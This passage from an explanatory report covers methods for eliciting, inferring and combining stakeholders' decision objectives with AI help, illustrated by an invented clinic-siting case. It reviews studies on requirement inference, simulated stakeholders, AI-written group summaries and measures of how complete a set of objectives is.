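Simon and Siebert recommend a four-step procedure that divides the work in a similar way. They demonstrate it on the military energy decision.

| Step | Who does it | Objectives in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft two separate lists | People first, then the AI | 9 and 12 |
| 2. Merge the lists | People | 9 |
| 3a. Improve each objective | AI | 9 |
| 3b. Group and prune | People | 6 |
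| 4. Check the whole set | People | 6, possibly fewer |

In the first step, people write their list before seeing the AI's, so that it doesn't anchor them. The warning and numerical target that helped the business students would fit here. For the demonstration, the researchers made up a deliberately imperfect human list of nine objectives, such as minimising energy cost and maximising domestic energy jobs. The AI then wrote 12 of its own, using the detailed prompt with Keeney's devices.

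The second step is to merge the lists. Six objectives appeared on both lists in some form, and nine appeared on only one. Of those nine, Simon and Siebert kept the three they judged essential and nonredundant. One, minimising energy consumption, came from the human list. The other two, protecting the energy supply from hostile interference and reducing the logistical burden of supplying energy, came from the AI's list.

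In the third step, the AI first improves the objectives one at a time, which is its strength. The prompt asks only for objectives that are controllable, measurable, operational and understandable. In the example, the AI changed "environmental protection from energy-related activities" to "protection of air, water, and land from energy-related harm", which is easier to measure. People can reject any change that makes the set worse.

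People then deal with the relationships between objectives, which the AI handles badly. In the example, the researchers made five changes:

- They merged keeping operations going during disruptions with protecting energy systems from attack, to give "minimize vulnerability of supply and logistics".
- They deleted operational readiness, because it matters only as a means to mission capability.
- They deleted the weight, volume and complexity of energy systems, because other objectives already captured their costs and effects.
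- They replaced value per dollar with net economic impact, because other objectives already covered the non-monetary benefits.
- They shortened "minimize total energy use without reducing mission capability" to "maximize mission capability", because other objectives already reflected the effects of using energy.

Six objectives remained: vulnerability, economic impact, mission capability, environmental protection, personnel safety, and less reliance on energy sources that adversaries control or that are prone to disruption.

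The final step is for the decision makers to discuss the whole set and confirm it. The researchers suggest that senior defence officials might see reducing vulnerability as merely a means to mission capability and safety. The same could be true of reducing reliance on adversaries' energy. So even this carefully pruned set may count some benefits twice.

The demonstration shows how the steps work, but not that the AI helps people remember objectives they have forgotten. All six final objectives have a counterpart on the original human list, so the AI's draft mainly contributed better wording and more attention to hostile attacks. Since the researchers invented the human list, this is weak evidence of what would happen with a real one. They have not compared the procedure with people or AI working alone, and they say a trial in a real organisation would be valuable.

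Merging could also undo some of the benefit of having two lists. In the example, it removed six objectives: domestic energy jobs and political friction from the human list, and legal compliance, health impacts, the resilience of critical systems and meeting energy needs in all environments from the AI's. Some of these overlapped with objectives that stayed, but a real official might care about domestic jobs for their own sake. The people whose objectives are being merged should see what the analyst proposes to delete. In the clinic illustration, an analyst might drop "maximise step-free access", reasoning that travel time already covers getting to the clinic, but a resident who uses a wheelchair would know that a short journey doesn't help if the entrance has steps.

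## Inferring unstated objectives from conversations, records and choices

A resident who uses a wheelchair may have shown that steps are a problem for her long before anyone drafts a list of objectives. She might have raised the problem at a public meeting, complained about it in an online review of her current clinic, or switched to a clinic further away that has a ramp. An AI agent that searches this evidence could find her objective without taking up more of her time. Her comment at the meeting would be the easiest to interpret because she was telling the city about the problem. She wrote the review for other patients, and she could have had many reasons for switching clinics.

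### What people said in interviews

*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes LENS, a system that searches interview transcripts for software requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first extracts the requirements people explicitly asked for. It then rereads the transcript alongside a description of the organisation's existing software and infers "latent" requirements, which are useful features nobody asked for. It writes each requirement as a role, a goal and a reason, and links it to its source passage.

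In one interview, an employee of a cybersecurity company asked for software to bring together information about analysts' performance. The model inferred a further requirement, that software should transcribe and check recorded calls so that managers spend less time listening to them. Transcribing calls is only a means to the objective, which is saving managers' time. Because the objective is in the reason given for the requirement, anyone using LENS to build an objective set should look mainly at the reasons.

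The researchers tested LENS on twelve interviews at eSentire, each about an hour long. One researcher listed the explicit requirements by hand, and experts at the company checked the list. The researchers then ran the model at four settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are.

| Temperature | Requirements extracted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50% | 94% |
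| 0.35 | 26 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 22 | 73% | 100% |
| 1 | 37 | 41% | 94% |

The best result, 73% precision with 100% recall, comes from choosing among four settings on the same transcripts, so LENS would probably be less precise on new ones. The percentages imply that people made only about 16 explicit requests in nearly twelve hours of conversation, so missing one would lower recall to 94%.

About two thirds of the false positives came from people describing work they did by hand, which the model classified as requests for automation despite instructions not to. Another 17% came from remarks about existing automation, and 17% from requests for confirmation. For example, when someone said that a process was now automated, "right?", the model recorded a wish to automate it. These percentages match four, one and one of the six false positives at the best temperature, so the evidence that requests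 for confirmation cause errors may be a single remark.

Sivakumar and colleagues suggest removing such phrases before the model reads the transcript, but this could hide real objectives. In the clinic illustration, a resident who asks "There'll be a ramp, right?" is checking a fact, but presumably also wants a ramp.

LENS inferred 104 latent requirements, more than six times as many as people had asked for. Two experts from the company rated them, and judged that 73% and 77% would save time. But they often disagreed about particular requirements, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One expected 27% of the requirements to save a lot of time, and the other expected 57% to.

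The experts rated whether a feature would save time, and nobody asked the interviewees whether they wanted it, so the 75% figure doesn't show how often LENS was right about what people wanted. A manager might like listening to calls because it helps her get to know her analysts, and the analysts might object to software checking their calls. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a latent requirement should also include whether stakeholders would accept the requirement.

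A list of requirements also doesn't show how the requirements affect one another. *LAMDA* (2026) presents a method for turning text into an influence diagram, in which arrows connect decisions, uncertain events and the values at stake. The method prompts a language model for the parts of the diagram, checks them and regenerates any that have problems. On a set of typical decision problems, it made better decisions than language models alone. The researchers also applied it to disease-control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic. They note that people still need to review and refine the diagrams.

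Such diagrams could help distinguish means from ends, for example with an arrow from staff retention to appointments honoured. But if the union representative values retention for its own sake and nobody says so in the discussion, the diagram will probably leave that out.

### Rewriting people's own statements

A model can also infer what someone's statement leaves out and rewrite the statement for them to check. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues tried this in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) with 26 software engineering students and professionals. Each participant wrote five requirements for a new programming tool. GPT-4o then rewrote them to be clearer and more complete, using details such as the participant's age, education and experience with similar tools.

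Participants reported that 43% of the 130 revisions added something important they had not mentioned, and that 35% helped them understand their own requirement better. They found factual or logical errors in seven revisions (5%). The ten most experienced participants found six of the seven among the 50 revisions they checked, a rate of 12%, compared with about 1% for everyone else. Mircea and colleagues think experienced users were better at spotting mistakes. If so, the less experienced participants probably approved some faulty revisions.

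The 43% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many forgotten objectives the model recovered. A participant who called an addition important might have remembered something she already wanted, or might just have liked a new idea. The researchers also didn't test how much participants would have added on their own if warned that their statements were incomplete, which worked well with the business students. Because each revision started from something the person had written, the model may greatly improve a resident's sentence about parking but probably won't add one about noise if she didn't mention it.

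### What people wrote about their dilemmas

Records that people wrote for other purposes can cover far more people than interviews. Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*, collected over 100,000 descriptions of difficult choices, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for advice. They processed them in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3.5, picked out posts about a choice between exactly two options.
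2. It described the options and wrote three benefits and three costs for each, giving 1.2 million in total.
3. Another model converted each benefit or cost into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
4. A program compared these numbers with those for sentences describing 207 attributes. For example, "increases wealth" describes the attribute of money.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. If $a$ and $b$ are the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, then

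$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is close to 1 when the two sentences have similar meanings. This let the researchers score every option on every attribute.

Bhatia and colleagues took the 207 attributes from earlier research, including 135 from work on human goals, rather than having the language model discover them. A benefit or drawback that fits none of the attributes still gets a score on all of them, which can hide the fact that one is missing. In the clinic example, a complaint about steps might score highest on something like safety, and nobody would notice that the list had no attribute for access.

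People who checked 100 of the dilemmas judged about 90% of the benefits and costs accurate. Accuracy fell slightly for the second and third items in each set, perhaps because the model had to write three even if the post gave only one. If a post gave eight reasons for an option, the model had to leave out five. The check didn't count these omissions, so it measured something like precision but not recall.

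Bhatia and colleagues also tested whether the attributes could predict choices. In one experiment, participants rated their preferences in eight dilemmas that set family closeness against financial prudence. A model that weighted the attributes separately for each participant explained 24% of the variation in ratings. But with only eight ratings per person, even randomly generated attributes explained 14%.

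In two further experiments, participants wrote down their thoughts about a dilemma and marked which option each thought favoured. The balance of these thoughts explained 42% of the variation in preferences in one experiment and 32% in the other. When a language model judged which option each thought favoured, the figures fell to 34% and 17%, so its judgements captured less about people's preferences than the participants' own.

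A collection like this could provide the master lists that most personal decisions lack. An agent helping someone decide whether to move abroad for a job could find a few hundred posts about similar moves, group the benefits and drawbacks by meaning, and turn each group into an objective. The person would write their own list before ticking items on the agent's. Each poster may have forgotten half of their objectives, but different people forget different things, so the pooled list could still be fairly complete.

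The original benefits and costs would be more useful for this than the 207 attributes, because "money" is too broad to remind anyone of pension rights or the price of flights home. Bhatia and colleagues did not test the collection as a master list, and it has gaps. The forum bans posts about buying cars, and few of its dilemmas involve religion or physical health. The researchers also warn that people may be unaware of some influences on their choices or struggle to describe them. A city would need different records, such as complaints about existing clinics and objections to past planning applications.

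Records are less reliable as evidence of what one person wants. Suppose that five years ago a resident complained about parking at her clinic. An agent might infer that she wants more parking spaces, but she may have stopped driving since then. The complaint would still be useful for a master list of objectives, because other people drive to the clinic.

### What people chose

Past choices are even harder to interpret, because different objectives can lead to the same choice. Suppose an agent has only the city's decisions about where to put a library, a swimming pool and a youth centre. The city may have wanted to minimise cost and travel time, or to minimise cost and maximise trade for town-centre shops. In both theories, cost has a weight of 0.4 and the other objective has a weight of 0.6.

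The table shows the chosen site's lead over the rejected one on each objective, and its overall lead under each theory. The last row compares two possible sites for the clinic, one beside the railway station and one in an empty department store.

| Decision | Lead on travel time | Lead on shop trade | Lead on cost | Overall lead: travel and cost | Overall lead: trade and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
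| Library | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Swimming pool | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Youth centre | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Clinic: station over department store | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.36 |

Both theories explain all three past decisions, but one implies choosing the station for the clinic and the other implies choosing the department store. In the past decisions, the sites with shorter journeys were also better for the shops, so the agent can't tell which objective the city cared about. More decisions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the agent needs one in which the two objectives conflict. If the records contain none, it can describe two imaginary sites and ask the council to choose.

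Past choices also can't reveal an objective on which the options never differed, such as step-free access if every building had a level entrance.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even a perfectly designed set of choices reveals what people want only if their choices reflect it. People also make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate mistakes from preferences. They describe a person using two parts. The reward function, $R$, scores how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner, $p$, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Together they produce her policy, $\pi$, which is what she would do in every situation:

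$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows her policy perfectly still has one equation with two unknowns. In fact, for any reward function at all, there is some planner that produces exactly the same behaviour. Take a resident who always goes to the nearest clinic:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Short journeys, among other things | Fairly sensibly, with some human biases |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore what she wants |
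| To do exactly what she does | By always doing what she most wants at that moment |
| To avoid everything she does | By always doing what she least wants at that moment |

The last three explanations are absurd, but they predict every visit she will make as well as the first explanation does, so watching her for longer can't rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must reproduce all of the resident's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one that just describes the behaviour. The programs for the absurd explanations are little longer than that. The program for the sensible explanation has to specify both her wants and her particular biases,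 which they argue makes it longer.

An explanation can also be reversed by changing the sign of everything she wants and assuming she pursues the opposite of her wants. This adds almost nothing to the program and predicts the same behaviour, so the agent can't use simplicity to determine whether she likes short journeys or hates them.

Guessing a person's objectives wrong could have severe consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, if an agent knows nothing about how rational a person is, any policy it follows could lead to at least half of the maximum possible loss.

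People still infer each other's preferences every day. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people do this using "normative assumptions", such as ideas about what counts as a mistake, which they could not have learned from observation alone. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they share many of these assumptions. A language model has presumably learned many of them from human writing, so it would be unlikely to propose that the resident hates short journeys.

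More ordinary ambiguities are harder to resolve. The resident may like the nearest clinic because it is close, or she may prefer one across town but have put off registering there. In either case, an agent using GUIDE's formula, which treats mistakes as random, would count each visit as more evidence that she prefers the nearest clinic. Some researchers instead model specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and infer these together with the person's preferences. This can work if they have chosen the right biases.

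The agent could also ask her. Her answer is also behaviour, so asking avoids the problem only if the agent assumes that people mostly know what they want and report it honestly. That is usually more plausible than assuming they always choose well. It gives the agent good reason to believe her if she says she would prefer the clinic across town, but little reason to conclude that she doesn't care about step-free access because she didn't mention it, since people forget many of their objectives.

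### Developers' rules on unstated goals

AI developers have written rules for what a model should do when it suspects that someone has an unstated goal. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. When it updated the Model Spec in October 2026, OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want.

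OpenAI also warns against assuming too much. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that criticises both models that follow instructions only literally and any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, if someone might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, an agent that notices a resident's questions about ramps should suggest step-free access to her as an objective rather than add it without asking.

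Mowshowitz also writes that, under the Spec's new guidance on personal context, models should use what they know about a user, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. Using personal context silently is a poor way to build a set of objectives, though it may suit a restaurant recommendation. If an agent silently gives parking more weight because a resident once complained about it, she has no opportunity to correct the inference. Mowshowitz also argues that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

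Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to set out its intentions for its Claude models and to train them. The document distinguishes between what someone wants from a particular exchange and the deeper goals behind the request. For instance, a councillor who asks which clinic site is cheapest to build on may be trying to protect the city's budget, and so might also want to know that the cheapest site would cost more to run. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

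An agent could respect both companies' rules by showing people each objective it has inferred and the evidence for it, then asking them to accept, change or reject it. LENS already links each requirement to a passage in the transcript. If the agent showed the resident her question about the ramp, she might explain that she was asking on her mother's behalf and doesn't need a ramp herself.

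## Combining the objectives of many stakeholders

A public decision affects many people who want different things, and nobody can list objectives for all of them. For example, a city may know that a resident's mother needs a ramp only because her daughter happened to ask. Pooling many people's lists fills gaps, but it can also lose objectives, because somebody has to choose whose lists to collect and decide which items mean the same thing.

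### From separate lists to one

Bond and colleagues recommended a procedure for groups and public agencies alongside their 2010 experiments. For the clinic, it would go roughly like this:

1. The city works out who has a stake in the decision, such as patients, carers, nurses, neighbours and taxpayers.
2. Each person lists objectives alone and then tries to double the list, before any discussion.
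3. The city forms the union of the lists, which contains every objective that appears on at least one of them.
4. It removes duplicates and gives similar objectives a common wording.
5. It sends the combined list to all the stakeholders and shows each of them where their own objectives went.

If the group can meet after step 2, Bond and colleagues suggest that members take turns reading out one objective at a time, so that everyone sees their own objectives added to the list. The discussion will probably produce some objectives that nobody had written down, and these go on the list too.

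For large organisations, it can help to build a separate set of objectives for each group first. *Structuring Objectives for Problems of Public Interest* illustrates this with plans for shipping spent nuclear fuel to a repository. The analysis drew on discussions with people from the nuclear industry, state governments, and environmental and public interest organisations. Each group got its own hierarchy, in which broad objectives branch into specific ones. A combined hierarchy then covered health and safety, economics, equity, flexibility, scheduling, and environmental, social and political impacts.

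An AI agent could help at every step. It could suggest groups the city has overlooked, interview a thousand residents separately, and propose which objectives to merge. It could also keep a record that links every item on the final list to the people who raised it and the words they used. The city could hardly carry out step 5 for a thousand people without such a record.

The combined list is usually too long for scoring options. Bond and colleagues give an example in which, out of 30 objectives, 19 might help people invent options, 8 might help screen out poor ones, and only 5 might enter the formal comparison. The record should also show how each objective is used. A resident who asked for a covered bus stop might then learn that her objective does not affect the choice of site but is now in the architect's brief.

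### How much of the list a few people produce

The Seagate Software case shows how much pooling can achieve. Bond and colleagues published a table of which of the 12 executives named each of the 39 objectives. The calculation below is new to this report and uses that table to find how much of the list a smaller group would have produced.

Take the objective "be a good corporate citizen", which only one executive named. Three executives chosen at random will include that person 3 times in 12, so they have a 25% chance of producing the objective. In general, if $k$ of the 12 executives named an objective, the chance that a random group of $n$ produces it is

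$$1 - \binom{12-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{12}{n}$$

The second term is the share of possible groups that contain none of the $k$ executives. For an objective that six executives named, 20 of the 220 possible groups of three contain none of them, so the chance that a group produces it is 91%. Adding up these chances for all 39 objectives gives the average number of objectives a group would produce.

| Executives chosen at random | Objectives produced, on average | Share of the 39 |
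|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 36% |
| 2 | 22.7 | 58% |
| 3 | 28.0 | 72% |
| 6 | 35.2 | 90% |
| 9 | 37.9 | 97% |
| 12 | 39 | 100% |

Adding two people doubles the share. No prompt in the 2010 experiments clearly helped one person working alone as much, though the comparison is loose because the decisions and lists were different. The 100% in the last row is true by definition, since the list consists of what these 12 people named. It doesn't account for objectives that all of them missed, which need a different kind of estimate.

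The last few objectives are the hardest to find. Six executives miss nearly four on average, about three of which only one or two people named. Many of these rare objectives concern people other than the executives. The three that only one executive named were about helping customers pursue their core business, recognising employees' achievements and being a good corporate citizen. On average, two executives named each of the five customer objectives, while 5.7 named each of the 15 about building the best software organisation. Seagate might therefore have learned more from one customer than from a seventh executive.

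### Filling the empty chair

A group can't easily notice who is missing from it. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tested an AI tool meant to help with this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and were already keen on the subject. The tool transcribed their discussion and proposed three people whom their decisions might affect, each with a short biography. Students picked one and read what that person might object to or find missing.

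The tool often proposed owners of small local businesses and the university staff who would have to carry out the plans. The students were preparing questions for a panel of experts, and at least two groups added one about the effect on small businesses. One student valued hearing perspectives "that we hadn't thought of". Others found the tool's questions too general or already on their list. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have thought of the business owners if someone had simply asked them who was missing.

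This is the best use of a simulated stakeholder, because the simulation led to a question for real people. But one student warned that such a tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it raise missing points without inventing people to make them. A city short of time might well be tempted to have the simulated shopkeeper supply objectives too.

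### What simulated people get wrong

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four language models to answer questions as a member of a particular group, such as women or people with impaired vision. They compared the models' answers with those of real members and those of outsiders imitating members. The study covered 16 identities and 3,200 human participants.

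For some groups, the models' answers resembled those of outsiders more than those of members. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons about what life is like for people with impaired vision. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because text that mentions a group is often written by people outside it. A simulated blind resident might similarly talk about signs and handrails when a real one cares more about waiting times.

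The same confusion has occurred without AI. Wang and colleagues note that carers and relatives of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wishes for inclusion and less stigma went unheard. An agent that has read mostly carers' writing could repeat this mistake and record the carers' objectives as the patients'.

The simulated answers were also too alike. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to give only three of the five types of answer the researchers had defined. Making GPT-4's word choices more random turned its answers into nonsense before they became as varied as human answers. This is a serious fault when pooling objectives, because asking another person is useful only if they might mention something the others did not.

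Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have related problems. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical predictions from the same details. They also exaggerated the differences between groups. Americans' political leanings explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

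The two studies suggest that members of a simulated group are too alike, and that the groups differ too much from one another. An agent relying on them might tell the city that all pensioners want short journeys and all parents want parking. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that receive only demographic details, and richer information about a person may give better results. Both studies also measured opinions rather than objectives.

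Simulation does better with averages. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which language models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. But averages matter little when the aim is to find an objective that few people hold. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a more useful finding, that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they reproduce it through role-play. The city should therefore ask a model what wheelchair users might want from a clinic and how they might disagree, instead of telling it to answer as a wheelchair user. It can then ask real wheelchair users about the model's answers, and leave each objective marked as unconfirmed until one of them adopts it.

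### Two meanings of "safety"

Suppose, again as an illustration, that patients and nurses both list "maximise safety". The patients are thinking of infections and wrong prescriptions. The nurses are thinking of assaults, and of the walk to their cars after a late shift. These are the invented forecasts:

| | Station site | Ring-road site |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed by infections or errors each year | 4 | 4 |
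| Assaults and threats against staff each year | 2 | 9 |

An AI that groups statements by meaning will probably merge the two, since the words are identical. If the planners then measure safety by harm to patients, the sites tie and safety has no effect on the choice. The nurses' objective has been lost, but showing everyone the final list won't reveal the error, because the nurses will see "safety" and approve.

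Some of the business students' loose matches treated different objectives as the same in the same way. One student matched "a good chance of providing a full-time offer" to finding out whether the field was a good long-term fit, but an internship can lead to an offer in a field the student has learned to dislike.

Before merging two objectives, an agent should check whether any option could do well on one and badly on the other. The ring-road site does well on only one of "minimise harm to patients from care" and "minimise violence against staff", so the city should keep them separate. The agent should still merge objectives that mean the same thing, such as "short journey" and "quick to get to", because otherwise they would be counted twice. When it reports back, it should show each group its original words and the measure the planners will use.

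### Minority objectives in AI-written summaries

A city could ask an AI to write a single statement of what residents want instead of keeping a long list. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, which does something similar for opinions. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the leading statements. Members then criticise the one they collectively prefer, and the system drafts new versions.

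Participants preferred these statements to ones by human mediators, and the statements still reflected minority views. The researchers placed every text on a scale from agreement to disagreement and estimated how much weight each side had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. This is a good argument for step 5 of the procedure, since people who disliked the first draft could object and the second draft moved towards their views.

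However, the scale measures which side a statement leans towards, not whether it includes people's reasons. A statement could lean against the ring-road site without mentioning the nurses' walk to their cars. The system also looks for wording that will rank well across the group, so it may leave out something only one person cares about. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule for combining rankings reflects a view of fairness. An earlier version of the system was tested with several rules, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissenting member. A union of objectives doesn't need such a rule, because it includes every objective, however few people hold it.

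Ordinary AI summaries are a greater risk. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions, including 1,000 on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. On tariffs, the opinions of people who thought their view was unusual scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's. That gap is small, but similar to the gap of about 0.07 between the overall scores of the best and worst models. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters.

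The researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. These scored about 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average, while randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap. Few of the people who wrote the unusual opinions thought of themselves as a minority. Someone who doesn't know that her concern is rare has no reason to check whether the summary left it out, so the agent has to check for her by going through the record and confirming that every objective is on the final list.

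Asking people whether they felt included is not an adequate check. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided a real charity budget in groups of three, some with an AI facilitator. Participants preferred the facilitator, mainly because it felt more inclusive, but the facilitator did not make participation more equal. It also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points.

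A junior nurse may not want a record showing her manager that she listed "minimise bullying". The AI could pass on her view anonymously. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI paraphrased dissenters' private messages and mixed them with its own arguments to hide who had written them. Dissenters took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The majority discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, which left the dissenters feeling ignored. The fuller report, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), argues that minority members need to keep ownership of their views and have them visible. An agent collecting objectives could let the nurse choose how it describes her, for example with the label "raised by a nurse",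 which withholds her name but shows that a person holds the objective.

### Agreeing on the list without agreeing on the weights

People can accept the same list of objectives and still prefer different actions. *Multiple-Objective Decision Analysis Involving Multiple Stakeholders* (Keller, Simon and Wang, 2009) describes cases, including a merger of two professional societies, where one set of objectives suited everyone and only the weights differed. In other cases, the objectives differed so much that each party needed its own set, as when the hardware chain Home Depot wanted to open a store in a small Californian city. Keller (2015) gives another example of a shared set, for decisions about distributing potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid after a nuclear accident. Regions that weigh these objectives differently may choose different policies.

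The same can happen with sites A and B from the earlier clinic example. Suppose patients and nurses accept all four objectives and agree on every score, but weight the objectives differently.

| | Travel time | Cost | Retention | Noise | Value of site A | Value of site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' weights | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Nurses' weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

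Patients prefer A and nurses prefer B. If the city averages the two sets of weights, B scores higher, 0.67 to 0.61. If it counts the patients' weights three times as heavily because there are more patients, A scores higher, 0.67 to 0.65. Listing more objectives would not settle how much each group should count.

The number of people who name an objective depends partly on how easily it comes to mind, so it is an unreliable measure of how many people care about it. Only one Seagate executive mentioned being a good corporate citizen, but the others may have cared about it and forgotten it.

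The union of all stakeholders' objectives is still worth forming before anyone discusses weights. An objective left off the list gets a weight of zero for everybody, often without anyone noticing. Listing it allows any weight, but people who want zero have to argue for it openly.

An AI agent can then show what the disagreement depends on. In this example, site A wins only if the patients' weights count more than 2.2 times as much as the nurses'. The agent can calculate that threshold, but the councillors have to decide whether patients should count for that much and defend their decision to the nurses.

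## Measuring how complete a set is

After combining everyone's lists, a city still can't tell how much is missing, because nobody has a complete list to compare the result with. Researchers use five substitutes for that comparison. They compare a list with the items people tick on a master list or with a list that experts wrote, or they ask raters to judge how complete it is. They also test AI agents on simulated users whose preferences they know, and check whether a missing objective would change the decision. A list with serious gaps can do well on any of these tests.

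### Three scores for one list

Suppose the city somehow knows the eight objectives residents have for the clinic. The residents have divided 100 points among these objectives by importance. An AI agent has listed ten objectives. Six are among the eight, and the other four match nothing residents want.

| Objective residents hold | Importance | On the agent's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise patients' travel time | 25 | Yes |
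| Maximise step-free access | 20 | No |
| Minimise cost | 15 | Yes |
| Maximise staff retention | 15 | No |
| Minimise noise for neighbours | 10 | Yes |
| Maximise safety on the walk after dark | 5 | Yes |
| Maximise privacy at reception | 5 | Yes |
| Minimise disruption during building | 5 | Yes |

Write $H$ for the set of objectives people hold, $L$ for the agent's list and $w_h$ for the importance of objective $h$. The three scores are:

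$$\text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap L|}{|H|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap L|}{|L|} \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{h \in H \cap L} w_h}{\sum_{h \in H} w_h}$$

The agent's recall is 6/8, or 75%, and its precision is 6/10, or 60%. Its weighted recall is only 65%, because it missed two of the more important objectives. If it had missed privacy and building work instead, its recall would still be 75% but its weighted recall would be 90%.

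Weighted recall adds little when people rate nearly everything as important. In the internship experiment by Bond and colleagues, weighting each objective by its average rating raises the students' recall only from 46% to about 48%. Dividing a fixed number of points among the objectives, as the residents did, forces people to prioritize.

Adding objectives to a list can't lower either kind of recall. An agent that listed 200 objectives, including all eight, would score 100% on both kinds but have a precision of 4%, so a recall figure means little without the precision.

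Some researchers combine recall ($R$) and precision ($P$) into one number, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The ten-item list scores 0.67 and the 200-item list scores 0.08, which seems fair. But a list with 60% recall and 75% precision also scores 0.67, even though its faults are harder to repair. People can delete an objective they don't want as soon as they read it, but they may never think of one that is missing.

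### Master lists, expert lists and ratings

The objectives people tick on a master list are the most direct evidence of what they themselves want, but people can't tick an objective that the list lacks. Bond and colleagues' first list, for choosing a business school, had 28 items. Several students wrote in the same missing objectives, so the researchers added school ranking, alumni support, and the diversity of students and staff for the next experiment. They had missed school ranking, a familiar concern, even though they had consulted former students.

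The problem is worse if the AI being tested also writes the master list. Any objective it overlooks will then be missing from both lists, and its recall will look perfect. Someone else should compile the master list, preferably from several sources.

Comparing the AI's list with an expert list measures agreement with particular experts, who may have missed something themselves. The AI may also match the list from memory if its training data included the list or the documents the experts drew on. Rewording the prompts, as Simon and Siebert did, doesn't remove the original documents from the training data. A cleaner test would use unpublished expert lists and stop the agent from searching the web.

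A single expert list also doesn't show what counts as a good score. Researchers could ask two expert teams to list objectives for the same decision separately. If each team's list covered only 70% of the other's, an AI with 70% recall would do about as well as an expert team.

Raters can spot redundant objectives by reading a list, but to judge completeness they have to think of what is missing. Simon and Siebert acknowledge that their completeness ratings depended heavily on the published lists, so some of the close agreement between the two researchers presumably came from using the same expert list. A rater who has no such list and never thinks of step-free access could rate the clinic list as complete.

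### Simulated users with hidden preferences

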